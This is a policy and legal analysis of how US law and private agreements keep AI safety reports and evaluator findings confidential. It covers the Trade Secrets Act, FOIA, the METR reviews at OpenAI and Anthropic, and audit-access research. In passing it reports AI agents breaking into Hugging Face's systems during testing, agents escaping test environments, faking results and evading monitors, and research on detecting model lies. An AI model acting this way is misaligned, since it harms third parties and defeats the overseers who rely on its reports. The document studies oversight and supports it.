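An official who leaked the report would risk prosecution under the Trade Secrets Act, section 1905 of title 18. The Act is separate from the federal chapter on trade-secret theft and, despite its name, covers far more than trade secrets. It forbids federal employees to disclose what they learn through their work about a company's processes, operations, style of work or finances, unless the law authorises the disclosure. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, said it covers "practically any commercial or financial data" that federal employees collect, according to the Department of Justice's guide to lawsuits by companies that submit information. On that reading, the Act probably protects most of the safety report, including passages that are not trade secrets.

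The Act binds officers and employees of the United States and its agencies. The text in the Department of Commerce's *Disclosure of confidential information generally* also covers a few others, such as private-sector employees on assignment to an agency under a federal exchange programme. It does not list contractors or private auditors, whose duties must come from contracts or other statutes, and it does not cover state officials. The Act applies to people who disclose secrets while "being" an officer or employee, so it may not cover someone who resigns and then discloses them to a new employer.

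A convicted official faces a fine, up to a year in prison and removal from office. The version of the statute that the D.C. Circuit quoted in *McDonnell Douglas Corporation v. Sheila E. Widnall* (1995) capped the fine at $1,000, but the general federal limit for an offence of this grade is now $100,000. According to the Department of Justice's *Protection Of Government Property*, prosecutors must also prove that the official knew that agency policy, a regulation or a law forbade the disclosure. An official who accidentally sent the report to the wrong address would not meet that test.

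The Supreme Court interpreted the words "authorized by law" in *Chrysler v. Brown* (1979). Outsiders had asked for a car maker's employment reports, and a defence agency planned to release them under Labor Department regulations. The Court held that the regulations did not authorise the release. To do so, a regulation must affect private rights and obligations, rest on a power that Congress delegated, and follow the procedures that Congress requires. The Labor Department could not point to a statute that gave it power to release confidential business information, and it had issued the rules without first inviting public comment.

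An AI regulator therefore could not use an internal policy to give itself permission to publish developers' secrets. The Commerce Department has a small unit that tests AI models, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI, formerly CAISI). Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that no statute sets out the centre's responsibilities, including its voluntary testing agreements with developers. If the centre issued a rule allowing it to publish confidential reports, a developer could challenge it on the same grounds as Chrysler did.

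### A journalist asks for the report

Suppose a journalist requests the report under FOIA. Executive Order 12600, which President Reagan signed in 1987, requires agencies to have procedures for notifying the developer if they think they may have to release the report, and for allowing a reasonable time for objections. If the agency then decides to release it, it must explain in writing why it rejected the objections, early enough for the developer to go to court before the release date. The agency need not notify the developer if it has already decided to withhold the report.

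The agency next considers Exemption 4, which covers trade secrets and other confidential commercial information. FOIA's definition of a trade secret is narrower than the one in section 1839(3). It covers only a commercially valuable plan, formula, process or device that relates directly to how the company makes its product. In 2001 the D.C. Circuit refused to treat information about the physical features and performance of airbags as trade secrets, because it described the finished product and not how it was made. The training settings in the safety report would probably meet the definition, but the test scores look more like the airbag data.

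A company can sometimes persuade a court that its measurements are part of production. LAW.co's *Environmental Working Group v. Food Safety and Inspection Service* (2026) reproduces a ruling of 24 August 2026 on beef that Tyson Foods had marketed as climate-friendly. The Environmental Working Group wanted Tyson's table of emission sources and its method of calculating emissions. The judge held that both were trade secrets, because Tyson used them to raise the cattle differently and could not sell the beef under its climate label without them. A developer could make a similar argument about safety tests it uses to decide when to stop or change a training run.

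#### The test after Argus Leader

Information that is not a trade secret can still qualify for Exemption 4 if it is commercial, comes from outside the government and is confidential. For 45 years, courts generally treated information as confidential if its release would cause the company substantial competitive harm or make it harder for the government to get such information in future. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), a South Dakota newspaper had asked how much money individual shops received through the food stamp programme. The Supreme Court rejected the competitive-harm requirement and held that information is confidential at least when its owner actually and customarily keeps it private and the government received it under an assurance of privacy.

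The justices left open whether the assurance is always necessary. According to the Department of Justice's guide to Exemption 4, which mainly covers cases up to the end of 2022, courts have since disagreed. Some treat an assurance as one factor among several, while others have assumed that one is required, though it can be implied. In the Tyson case, the judge did not require an assurance because the company had submitted its papers voluntarily. Compelled safety reports may therefore be easier to obtain than volunteered ones, although at least one judge in Washington has applied the same standard to both.

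An agency can also rule out confidentiality in advance. In a 2020 case, a federal court in California held that employers' records had lost any claim to confidentiality because the Labor Department had announced that it intended to post them online. An AI statute could use this approach for test scores but not for code, though the announcement would have to come before the developer handed over the material.

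The requirement that information be commercial may matter more for safety research. In a 2023 case about the names of companies supplying execution drugs, the D.C. Circuit held that information is not commercial merely because disclosing it would have harmful commercial consequences. A New York court decided in 2021 that the government had not shown that details of Volkswagen's compliance programme were commercial, though a Washington court had accepted a similar claim about another corporation in 2018. A developer would argue that its safety process is part of the product it sells. That argument is fairly strong for the design of a monitor but weaker for the mere fact that a model evaded it, since courts have held that embarrassment is not a commercial interest.

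Exemption 4 is also limited to information "obtained from a person", which excludes information the government produces itself. In 1969 a court held that the Veterans Administration's test data on hearing aids did not come from a person, because the agency's own staff had tested the devices with government equipment. By the same reasoning, the exemption might not cover a model's scores on tests that federal staff design and run. But the boundary is uncertain. The Ninth Circuit has protected notes that federal inspectors made while examining a company's raisins at its plant, and other courts have protected government comments that would let a reader work out a company's data.

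#### Foreseeable harm

Since 2016, FOIA has also required an agency to release exempt information unless it reasonably foresees that release would harm an interest the exemption protects, or another law prohibits disclosure. This rule did not apply in *Argus Leader* because the newspaper's request predated it. The rule restores part of the competitive-harm test, though how much depends on the court. Federal judges in Washington and the federal appeals court for New York (the Second Circuit) look for harm to the company's commercial or financial interests. A judge in northern California held in 2019 that the loss of privacy is itself the harm, which means an agency can almost always meet the requirement.

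Even the stricter reading can be easy to satisfy. In the Tyson case, a company executive swore that competitors could copy the programme without paying to develop it, and the judge accepted this even though Tyson had agreed to stop making certain climate claims for five years. A developer could make a similar claim about a training method, but less easily about a low safety score.

The agency may also argue that it need not show harm, because the Trade Secrets Act prohibits disclosure. Before *Argus Leader*, the D.C. Circuit treated the Act as covering at least everything in Exemption 4, so an agency generally had to withhold exempt material unless another law authorised its release. The Seventh Circuit, which covers Illinois and two neighbouring states, read the Act more narrowly. *Argus Leader* widened the exemption but did not decide whether the Act's prohibition widened too.

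If only some passages are exempt, the agency must release any others that it can reasonably separate from them. The journalist might therefore receive the scores and the description of the deception, with the training settings and code blacked out.

#### The developer's suit to stop release

If the agency rejects the developer's objections, the developer can file a reverse-FOIA suit to block the release. Under *Chrysler*, FOIA itself gives the developer no right to secrecy, because its exemptions allow agencies to withhold records but do not require them to. The Trade Secrets Act does not let companies sue either. The developer can instead sue under the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on challenging agency decisions, and argue that the release is unlawful because the Trade Secrets Act forbids it.

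The developer has the burden of proof, and judges normally consider only the evidence that the agency had when it decided. If a company sends the agency a vague objection and saves its detailed evidence for court, the judge may refuse to consider that evidence. If both sides make equally plausible predictions about competitive harm, the agency wins. Courts have still blocked releases when an agency dismissed a company's evidence without answering it, as NASA did in a 1992 case that McDonnell Douglas won. There appears to be no published count of how often companies win these suits.

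### A secrecy clause written for FOIA

Congress can avoid most of these disputes by passing a statute that keeps safety reports secret. FOIA's Exemption 3 covers records protected by another statute if that statute leaves the agency no discretion to release them, sets particular criteria for withholding them, or identifies particular types of material to withhold. The agency does not have to show foreseeable harm to withhold these records. In the *Argus Leader* litigation, the Department of Agriculture first relied on Exemption 3 to withhold the food stamp data, but the Eighth Circuit decided that the exemption did not apply, according to a later opinion in the case on Midpage.

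A statute passed after the OPEN FOIA Act took effect in October 2009 must also cite Exemption 3 by its paragraph number, 552(b)(3). Congress added this rule so that members could see when a bill created a new exception to FOIA. An AI law that stated only that a regulator "shall keep safety reports confidential" would fail this test, however clear its purpose. The regulator would then have to rely on Exemption 4 or another exemption and defend its redactions document by document. Any FOIA clause in the FRONTIER Act, a pending federal bill, must satisfy the same rule.

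A broad Exemption 3 clause can keep a finding of danger from the public along with the developer's code. If the clause covered only weights, code and training methods, the rest of a report would be subject to the ordinary exemptions. The same division would also reduce takings claims.

### Sharing that bypasses FOIA

FOIA governs requests from the public, but another agency may also want a developer's report for its own work. The Trade Secrets Act has no general exception for disclosures within government, so the safest basis for sharing is a statute or valid regulation that permits it. Under the Paperwork Reduction Act, when one agency releases information to another, the secrecy penalties that applied to the first agency's staff also apply to the recipients. Executive Order 12600 does not require anyone to tell the developer about the sharing, because no one has made a FOIA request.

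AI testing already involves several agencies. The Brennan Center reports that the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency share responsibility for setting up the classified tests in the president's June 2026 order. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department's centre has its own agreements, including some with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. With each additional agency, more people have access to the material. Classification restricts who may see it, but does not guarantee that officials will use it only to assess safety.

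#### The testing centre and the White House

ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), an Associated Press story of 8 November, reported that CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. It cited two former officials who did not want to be named. A month earlier, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), relaying a report by The Information, described a plan to move three senior officials from the centre. They would answer to Michael Kratsios, director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director.

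Neither story reports a leak of company secrets. The critics in the AP story fear political influence over the centre's findings, possibly in the industry's favour, while others think closer contact with the president could bring the centre more attention and money. An informal reporting line also creates a confidentiality problem. If staff discuss a developer's test results in a meeting or phone call, there may be no record of who learned what, and a later leak would be hard to trace.

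The Trade Secrets Act binds White House employees too, but it restricts only disclosure, not use. An official who learned from a safety report that a developer's next model was in trouble could take that into account when advising on a government contract, without telling anyone outside the government. Public access could also depend on which office holds the report, because the Office of Science and Technology Policy is subject to FOIA but the president's immediate advisers are not. A statute could address this by naming the offices that may receive reports, limiting the purposes for which they may use them and requiring a log of each transfer.

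#### Congress, states and courts

FOIA does not authorise agencies to withhold information from Congress. In *Ashland Oil v. FTC* (1976), the D.C. Circuit refused to stop the Federal Trade Commission from giving a House subcommittee an oil company's confidential estimates of its gas reserves. The court presumed that congressional committees would handle such material responsibly. If they do not, the developer has little protection. The Constitution gives members immunity for what they say in debate, so a senator could read the safety report aloud on the Senate floor without facing prosecution or a lawsuit.

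State attorneys general have no comparable general right to federal files. Some statutes provide access to particular agencies' files. The Federal Trade Commission, for example, may share certain investigative material with state law enforcement officials who certify that they will keep it confidential and use it only for official law enforcement. Without such terms, a report held by a state may be open to requests under a state public-records law with different exemptions. A state attorney general can also demand the report directly from the developer under state law.

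Courts can order a party to disclose material to its opponent in a lawsuit while keeping that material from the public. Environmental Working Group saw the Tyson papers in a separate consumer-protection case, under a protective order that later required it to give them up. It then lost its FOIA suit for the same papers.

### After a leak

Once the safety report is public, a reverse-FOIA suit is useless because the court can no longer prevent the release. A developer that acts quickly might still get a court order to stop a recipient from spreading the material. In 1993 a federal court in Oregon issued a preliminary injunction against someone who had received a secret chemical formula through a mistaken FOIA release. Such an injunction is much less likely to work after thousands of people have downloaded a file, and one against a newspaper would face serious First Amendment objections.

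The developer can ask the Justice Department to prosecute the official, but cannot prosecute the official itself. To seek damages, it might sue under the Federal Tort Claims Act, which allows suits against the United States for some wrongs that its employees commit at work. In *Jerome Stevens Pharmaceuticals v. FDA* (2005), a drug company alleged that the Food and Drug Administration had posted its trade secrets on the agency's website. The government argued that the Act exempts decisions involving official discretion. The D.C. Circuit let the claim proceed because officials have no discretion to make a disclosure that the law forbids. The court did not decide whether the company should receive damages.

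A takings claim is more suitable when an agency publishes a secret under its legal powers than when a rogue employee leaks it, because the government can reply that it never authorised the leak and so took nothing. A developer that voluntarily shared material under a testing agreement may also have a contract claim, if the agreement contained an enforceable promise of secrecy. Companies subject to compulsory review may lack this remedy.

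No agency appears to publish figures on how often these claims succeed, and reported decisions awarding money for leaks by officials are rare. Some companies may settle or decide not to sue, so the number of court victories would not show how many leaks went uncompensated.

### When secrecy blocks a warning

Consumer and transparency advocates object that these rules put companies' interests ahead of the public's. An official who publishes too much risks prosecution and dismissal, but the Trade Secrets Act provides no penalty for staying silent about a hazard. Because the Act covers a company's "operations" as well as its secrets, a cautious agency lawyer could advise against describing almost any incident.

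After two Boeing 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people, the passenger group Flyers Rights asked the Federal Aviation Administration for documents on its decision to let the plane fly again. The courts allowed the agency to withhold Boeing's technical information and some of the agency's own comments on it, so independent experts could not fully check the reasoning behind the decision. The agency could still announce its conclusion and order repairs, which means the secrecy limited outside scrutiny more than it limited the agency's ability to warn the public.

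The Consumer Product Safety Commission operates under a stricter law. It must usually give a manufacturer 15 days' notice before naming its product in a public statement, and take reasonable steps to ensure the information is accurate and fair. Companies value the chance to correct mistakes, and the commission can shorten the period when public health requires it. But a two-week delay would matter a great deal if a regulator learned that a widely used AI agent was deleting its users' files.

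Confidentiality law does not explain every case of official silence. CAISSI stopped publishing its reports on AI systems in 2026, and by August Congress was asking why, according to ABC News. *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (Axios, 2026) reports that the White House decided to withhold a testing framework the government wrote itself, a decision that trade secrecy also cannot fully explain. If a statute allowed officials to publish safety findings but did not require it, they could still choose to withhold them.

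## Confidentiality terms for outside experts and private auditors

The Trade Secrets Act binds the officials who receive a safety report, but an agency may need outside experts to interpret the report, and several proposals would leave the review to private auditors. An outside reviewer can see a developer's secrets as a temporary federal employee, as a federal contractor, or under a private non-disclosure agreement (NDA) with the developer. For the same leak, the temporary employee could go to prison, the contractor could lose its federal work, and the private reviewer could be sued.

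### Employee, contractor or private reviewer

Federal agencies can appoint short-term experts as special government employees, who serve for no more than 130 days in any 365. The Trade Secrets Act applies to these experts and to researchers whom a university or nonprofit lends to an agency under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, so a knowing leak by either is a crime. Section 208 of title 18 makes it a separate crime for employees to work on a matter that affects their own finances, or those of a spouse, an outside employer or a company with which they are negotiating for a job. An expert with a large shareholding in a developer would normally have to sell it or stay out of the review, unless the agency granted a waiver. The rule could also exclude someone on leave from a consultancy that sells audits to the same developer.

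Temporary employees have the least freedom to publish, because the agency decides what to release. In *Garcetti v. Ceballos* (2006), the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment does not protect public employees from discipline for statements they make as part of their official duties. An expert hired this way who wrote a damning assessment of a model would have no right to have it released.

A contractor's duties come mainly from the contract. The Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's main purchasing rulebook, has long required firms that see other companies' proprietary information while advising an agency to sign agreements with those companies. The firm promises to protect the information and use it only for that job, and the developer can enforce that promise itself. The government can also end the contract and bar the firm from future federal work. Congress can go further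 by treating contractors as federal employees under a secrecy offence, as it has for contractors who handle confidential chemical data.

Conflict-of-interest rules for contractors focus on the firm. An agency asks whether the firm's other business would bias its advice or give it an unfair advantage, and it can accept safeguards instead of excluding the firm. A standard federal clause lets contractors publish data they produce, such as their own test scores, but makes them respect restrictive markings on data they receive, such as the developer's training settings. Agencies also write stricter terms, particularly in defence contracts.

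An NDA binds only the people and organisations that sign it, and they negotiate its terms, including those on conflicts of interest and the right to publish. If a reviewer breaks the agreement, the developer can sue for damages and ask a court to stop further disclosure. The reviewer can be criminally liable only if the leak also meets the demanding definition of trade secret theft. Federal law adds one term for individual consultants. A developer can seek extra damages or legal fees from them for misusing a secret only if it told them in the agreement that they may report suspected crimes in confidence to officials or attorneys.

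Most outside review of frontier models is now done under private agreements, so a reviewer's freedom to publish depends on bargaining power. The auditors that six companies have promised to hire by 31 December 2026 will presumably work under such agreements too. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) observe in *Frontier AI Auditing* that developers usually grant access through individually negotiated contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and that developers can influence the timing, scope and publication of the results.

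### What the developers asked for

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and days later OpenAI promised reviewers "editorial independence". But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026), published on 13 October, reported that in private talks both companies had sought significant control over publication, citing two unnamed people familiar with the talks.

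The companies' positions seem to have been changing. Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, dates the demands for strict control to at least 5 October, and reports that Anthropic's talks with some reviewers had apparently moved on by 8 October. Anthropic replied that its established reviewers choose their own methods and decide what to publish, but it keeps a right to review and approve reports by new firms while they learn how its models work. OpenAI said it was not seeking the right to approve entire reports. It usually cuts confidential details and lets reviewers disclose any extensive cuts.

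If a reviewer needs the developer's approval to publish a report, the developer can suppress its conclusion or delay it until the model is already on sale. A developer that can only redact the report can hide the evidence, but readers still learn what the reviewer concluded. This makes Anthropic's exception for new firms more troubling than it sounds, because new firms are in the weakest position to argue.

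The companies also wanted to restrict embedded evaluators. According to Reuters, the ideas under discussion included having the developer's employees watch the evaluators work and barring an evaluator embedded at one laboratory from working at another at the same time. An observer may deter copying, but an engineer may be less candid in an interview if a colleague is listening.

A bar on working at two laboratories would matter most if it applied to whole organisations. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, ran a pilot assessment at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, described in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. An organisation-wide bar would have prevented METR from comparing the four companies. A bar on individuals would only require METR to use separate staff for each company, though few people have the necessary skills.

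Restrictions on an evaluator's next job raise a separate legal problem because California, where several of the largest developers have their headquarters, refuses to enforce most agreements that limit where people can work after leaving a job. Its courts are more lenient with restraints between businesses and ask whether they are reasonable, so a clause that limits an evaluation firm's simultaneous work for rivals has a better chance in court than one that bars an individual evaluator from joining a rival afterwards. Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for people who move in either direction between AI companies and audit firms. In California, those periods may require a statute.

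### The case for tight control

An evaluator inside a laboratory can learn valuable things without copying a file, such as why a training run failed or what proportion of one kind of data a successful run used. Such facts may be short enough to state in a sentence. The evaluator cannot forget them, and login records will not show whether they are passed on. Rival laboratories hire people with evaluators' skills, so a developer may reasonably worry that evaluators will make better guesses in their next job because of what they learned, even if they keep every promise of secrecy. Suing afterwards is a poor remedy because a small nonprofit could not pay for the loss of a technique worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

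Someone could also copy the model. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) cites research in which outsiders with ordinary query access worked out characteristics of a model, extracted training data or trained imitations. A reviewer with the weights could do much more, as could a hacker who broke into the reviewer's systems. An evaluator that holds material from several developers is an attractive target for a foreign intelligence service.

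There is also a safety argument for secrecy. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some information relevant to the company's safety work could help malicious actors, and that some, such as details of computing and training, is commercially sensitive. Anyone who thinks AI development is already moving too fast has a reason to keep a faster training method from other developers, even if sharing it would lose its owner no money. Secrecy can also let a reviewer see more, because a developer will open more files to someone who cannot publish them.

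METR (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality for the information it holds. It gives each unreleased model an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", and only the researchers evaluating that model may see its outputs. New staff practise answering awkward questions about confidential work, and METR keeps a log of slips and near misses. Staff may not comment on a developer using non-public information, and METR warns that even denying that they have access to a model can reveal something by elimination.

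Such measures reduce the risk of accidental leaks more than deliberate ones, and METR enforces its own rules. They also hinder public debate. In its policy, METR asks staff to avoid unofficial remarks, such as saying that no laboratory is close to some capability, so the people who know most about unreleased models may be unable to correct a false public claim about them.

### What an outside inquiry looked like

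In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices for what Goyal and colleagues call the only external investigation of the breach. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra came from METR, an AI safety organisation, and Ryan Greenblatt came from Redwood Research, another such organisation, on a contract with METR. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out the terms of the investigation.

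OpenAI and the researchers agreed on seven questions, including which models took part, what instructions the agents had, how they reasoned and whether they concealed their actions. OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the design of the test had contributed to the behaviour. The agreement excluded how the behaviour had arisen in training, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the security breach extended, and the quality of the company's own investigation and planned repairs. The researchers could therefore describe in detail what the agents had done, but not judge whether OpenAI had fixed the problem.

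They could not query the main model involved. OpenAI told them it had deactivated and encrypted the model and that its own researchers could not use it either. They had no direct access to data on OpenAI's infrastructure, but they could ask for additional datasets and spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

The original plan allowed two days. During the first two visits, the team worked from about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the team reported that this set was incomplete, OpenAI invited it back for a third visit and provided a broader set of 1,196, bringing the total to about 1,300. METR reports that the additional visits led it to expand and revise its findings significantly. OpenAI deserves credit for inviting the team back, but the team had no right to return. A law that fixed the reviewer's time and documents in advance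 could have left the team with only the first set.

OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the inquiry. METR's private report quoted more than 100 passages from the agents' chains of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem. OpenAI limited the public version to 30 quotations for intellectual property reasons, so the researchers paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI and METR negotiated the wording used to describe the cuts, and METR reported that no redactions removed information important to its conclusions, apart from those it noted.

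METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000, to analyse the transcripts. It also disclosed that its researchers knew their work might discourage developers from inviting outsiders to investigate the next incident, and that this influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions. The researchers stand by their conclusions. Their admission is a strong argument for compelled review, because a reviewer with a legal right to return has less reason to worry about offending the developer.

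### When the secret is the evidence

Redactions had a much larger effect in METR's next major assessment. In October 2026 Anthropic began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it made the redactions to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

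The agreement allowed METR to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether the findings depended significantly on the redacted material. METR therefore published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. But METR found some redactions hard to describe clearly without revealing what they concealed.

Anthropic did not use its power to prevent disagreement. It had set a threshold to give early warning of danger from automated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which draws on a private version of the company's report, METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. The review shows outsiders that the two organisations may disagree, but they are less able to tell who is right.

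A committee of the British Parliament asked Anthropic about the redactions in November. White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December to provide either the unredacted report or the missing information. White conceded that this made METR's work hard for others to verify and described the decision as a trade-off that the company continues to assess. A US congressional committee could subpoena the material after such a refusal, but an ordinary researcher could not.

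Reviewers object to redaction mainly because the same fact can be both a trade secret and evidence of danger. A person with knowledge of past dealings with the laboratories told Reuters that this overlap can lead to arguments and redactions. The overlap is especially hard to avoid in an assessment of research speed, because a competitor who saw Anthropic's internal measurements of how much AI is accelerating its work would also learn which uses of AI are worth copying.

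*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), written by a METR researcher in a personal capacity, argues that there is no settled method for measuring whether increasingly powerful systems might try to undermine human control. It is also hard to tell whether training has simply taught a model to do well on alignment tests. Redaction would do less harm if evaluators had settled methods, because readers could then trust a competent reviewer to apply them. If one small team sees the evidence and publishes only its judgement, other researchers cannot find its mistakes or build standards on its work. METR itself wrote that much of the redacted Anthropic evidence had several plausible interpretations, and a second opinion is most useful for evidence of that kind.

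Reviewers also want enough access to find out why a model misbehaved. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results. METR wants outside investigators to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data. Investigators in the OpenAI inquiry were not allowed to do either for the main model. Transcripts of an agent cheating may not show which part of its training taught it to cheat.

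The developers make a convincing case for keeping the details of a training method confidential, but so do the reviewers for disclosing the measurements behind a safety conclusion. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving the public a summary or redacted report, and giving the full report to the company's board and executives and, in some cases, regulators. This would let someone outside the company check whether a redaction protected a trade secret or hid something embarrassing, but it would not give independent researchers the evidence Cotra wants them to have. A statute could also give the reviewer a right to contest a redaction before a neutral official. As far as the public record shows, neither METR nor its partners had such a right in 2026.

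### Who chooses and pays the reviewer

A promise of editorial freedom protects a reviewer less if the reviewer depends on the developer for future contracts. Anthropic's own criteria say that evaluators should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Yet *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company pays the consultancy Accenture to place evaluators inside it. When Anthropic announced the arrangement, it said that pooled or government funding would be better. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose their financial relationships and that standard terms prevent companies from shopping for a favourable auditor.

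The developer also decides how much access an "embedded" assessor gets. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors but argues that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged in September. OpenAI presents the agreements as fulfilling its commitments to the White House. Both claims may be true, because the White House text does not define the access an assessor must have.

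### Employees who speak to reviewers

A reviewer's NDA does not determine what a developer's staff may tell the reviewer, because employees have their own duties of confidence. A dispute at OpenAI showed how these duties can conflict with outside assessment. On 9 October 2026 the company announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* that OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of its policies on sensitive information.

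The three researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said OpenAI had objected to the way he communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, all three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. OpenAI maintains that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". These accounts do not establish what information was shared or whether any of it was a trade secret, so they cannot show which side is right.

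The case exposes a gap in federal law. METR's evaluators are usually neither government officials nor attorneys, so the immunity for confidential reports of suspected crimes would not cover disclosures to them. An engineer who gives an outside evaluator a document without approval could face dismissal and a trade-secret claim, even if the document shows a serious hazard. A law that compels review could protect employees who answer a reviewer's questions in good faith. It would also need to specify which channel they should use, because developers have a legitimate interest in knowing who has received their secrets.

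### How courts share secrets between rivals

Courts have managed a similar conflict for decades, because companies often sue competitors and need to see the competitor's secrets to prove their case. The Supreme Court observed in *Federal Open Market Committee v. Merrill* (1979) that trade secrets have no absolute privilege against disclosure in litigation. Under Rule 26(c) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a judge can issue a protective order controlling who sees a secret and how. Anyone who breaks the order risks contempt of court, which is faster and more frightening than a suit for breach of contract.

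The federal court for northern California, which hears many technology cases, publishes a model order for highly sensitive material. Under the order, source code stays in a secured room on a computer with no internet or network connection. The other side's experts can search and read the code but cannot copy it onto a device, and they may request paper copies only of the limited portions they need for the case. The owner may watch them, but only to make sure they do not record, copy or transmit the code. An AI law could restrict a company's observers in the same way and also bar them from interviews.

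The model order also bars current and past employees of a party or its competitors from serving as experts, along with anyone either expects to hire. Before an expert sees the most sensitive material, the other side can learn about the expert's employment and recent clients, and can object. If the parties cannot agree, a judge decides. These rules are a clear precedent for the developers' demand that experts not work for rivals at the same time, but in court the company that owns the secret does not make the final decision on who may serve.

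In *Brown Bag Software v. Symantec* (1992), the Ninth Circuit upheld an order that barred a software company's in-house lawyer from seeing a competitor's trade secrets but let an independent consultant review them. The lawyer advised his employer on matters such as contracts and marketing, and the court thought that even an honest person would struggle to give that advice without using the secrets. By this reasoning, an AI review should exclude people who advise a rival on products or training, but need not exclude everyone who has worked for one.

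A protective order can restrict publication too. In *Seattle Times v. Rhinehart* (1984), a newspaper obtained information about a religious group's donors and members through a lawsuit, and the trial court ordered it not to publish that information. The Supreme Court upheld the order because there was good cause for it and the paper remained free to publish the same facts if it got them elsewhere. An NDA for a safety reviewer could have the same exception, so that a developer could not stop an expert from discussing information that was already public. But litigation usually ends in a public judgment, and courts require strong reasons to seal the evidence behind it. A private safety review has no equivalent stage at which the developer must justify its secrecy to the public.

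These methods transfer less well to AI in one respect, because examining a model may require running it thousands of times, while source code can be read on an isolated laptop in a secure room. By its third visit to OpenAI, METR's team was allowed to process up to 400 million tokens (fragments of text) a minute when analysing the transcripts. A laptop could not do this, so the review would have to take place in a sealed part of the developer's own computing system.

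The developer would then control the machines the reviewer worked on. In a copyright case against OpenAI, lawyers for *The New York Times* told the court in November 2024 that OpenAI engineers had erased results from the lawyers' searches on a machine OpenAI had provided. The lawyers did not allege that the erasure was deliberate, and OpenAI blamed a configuration change that the newspaper had requested. A review agreement should therefore require independent backups and a record of every change the developer makes to the reviewer's workspace.

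Brundage and colleagues propose two further protections. A small part of the audit team could see the most sensitive material on the developer's premises under a strict NDA, and an AI system could summarise or analyse information too sensitive to share directly. The first resembles what courts do now. The second needs more caution, because METR found AI agents unreliable when it used them to analyse the OpenAI transcripts. One agent missed a large amount of data while preparing an early chart, and the researchers did not notice for some time. A reviewer who could see only the AI's summary would be even less likely to catch such an error.

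### How much access an audit needs

Reviewers who demand less material cause fewer disputes about secrecy, so it helps to know when they can manage without a model's internal workings. Goyal and colleagues tested this by varying three resources: access to the model, data (the number of queries the auditor could make) and computing power. Access ranged from the model's final answer alone, to the raw scores or word probabilities behind it, to its hidden layers, which are the intermediate stages of its calculation. The researchers opened these layers one at a time, starting nearest the output.

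For each combination of access level and number of queries, researchers trained a small neural network, called a probe, to do the auditor's job and recorded its best score. They then looked for different combinations that produced the same score. If a probe with little access and many queries does as well as one with deep access and few queries, an auditor can trade one resource for the other. If additional access never improves the score, the auditor does not need it for that task.

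| Audit task | Models tested | Queries | Size of probe | What helped most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measure unequal treatment of two groups | 1,650 small classifiers | 4 to 100 per estimate | 500 to 200,000 parameters | Data and computing power |
| Detect substituted answers | 1,500 small classifiers | 1 to 1,400 per model | 500 to 100,000 parameters | Access, especially to early hidden layers |
| Detect lies | 4 large language models | 100 to 3,000 per model | 1,200 to 30,000 parameters | The first hidden layer opened |

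The fairness task measured the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups. If *f(x)* is the prediction and *A* marks the group, the gap is |E[*f(x)* | *A* = 1] − E[*f(x)* | *A* = 0]|, where E is the average. The researchers rewarded or penalised unequal treatment during training at 11 strengths, and trained 150 models at each, to produce a wide range of gaps. This gap is visible in a model's answers, which helps explain why more queries were more useful than access to its internals.

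In the second task, the auditor had to detect whether a developer had reported the model's real response to a query or dishonestly substituted its response to a different input. A substituted response can look normal because the model produced it. Access to the model's hidden layers was decisive because it gave the auditor something to compare with the reported answer.

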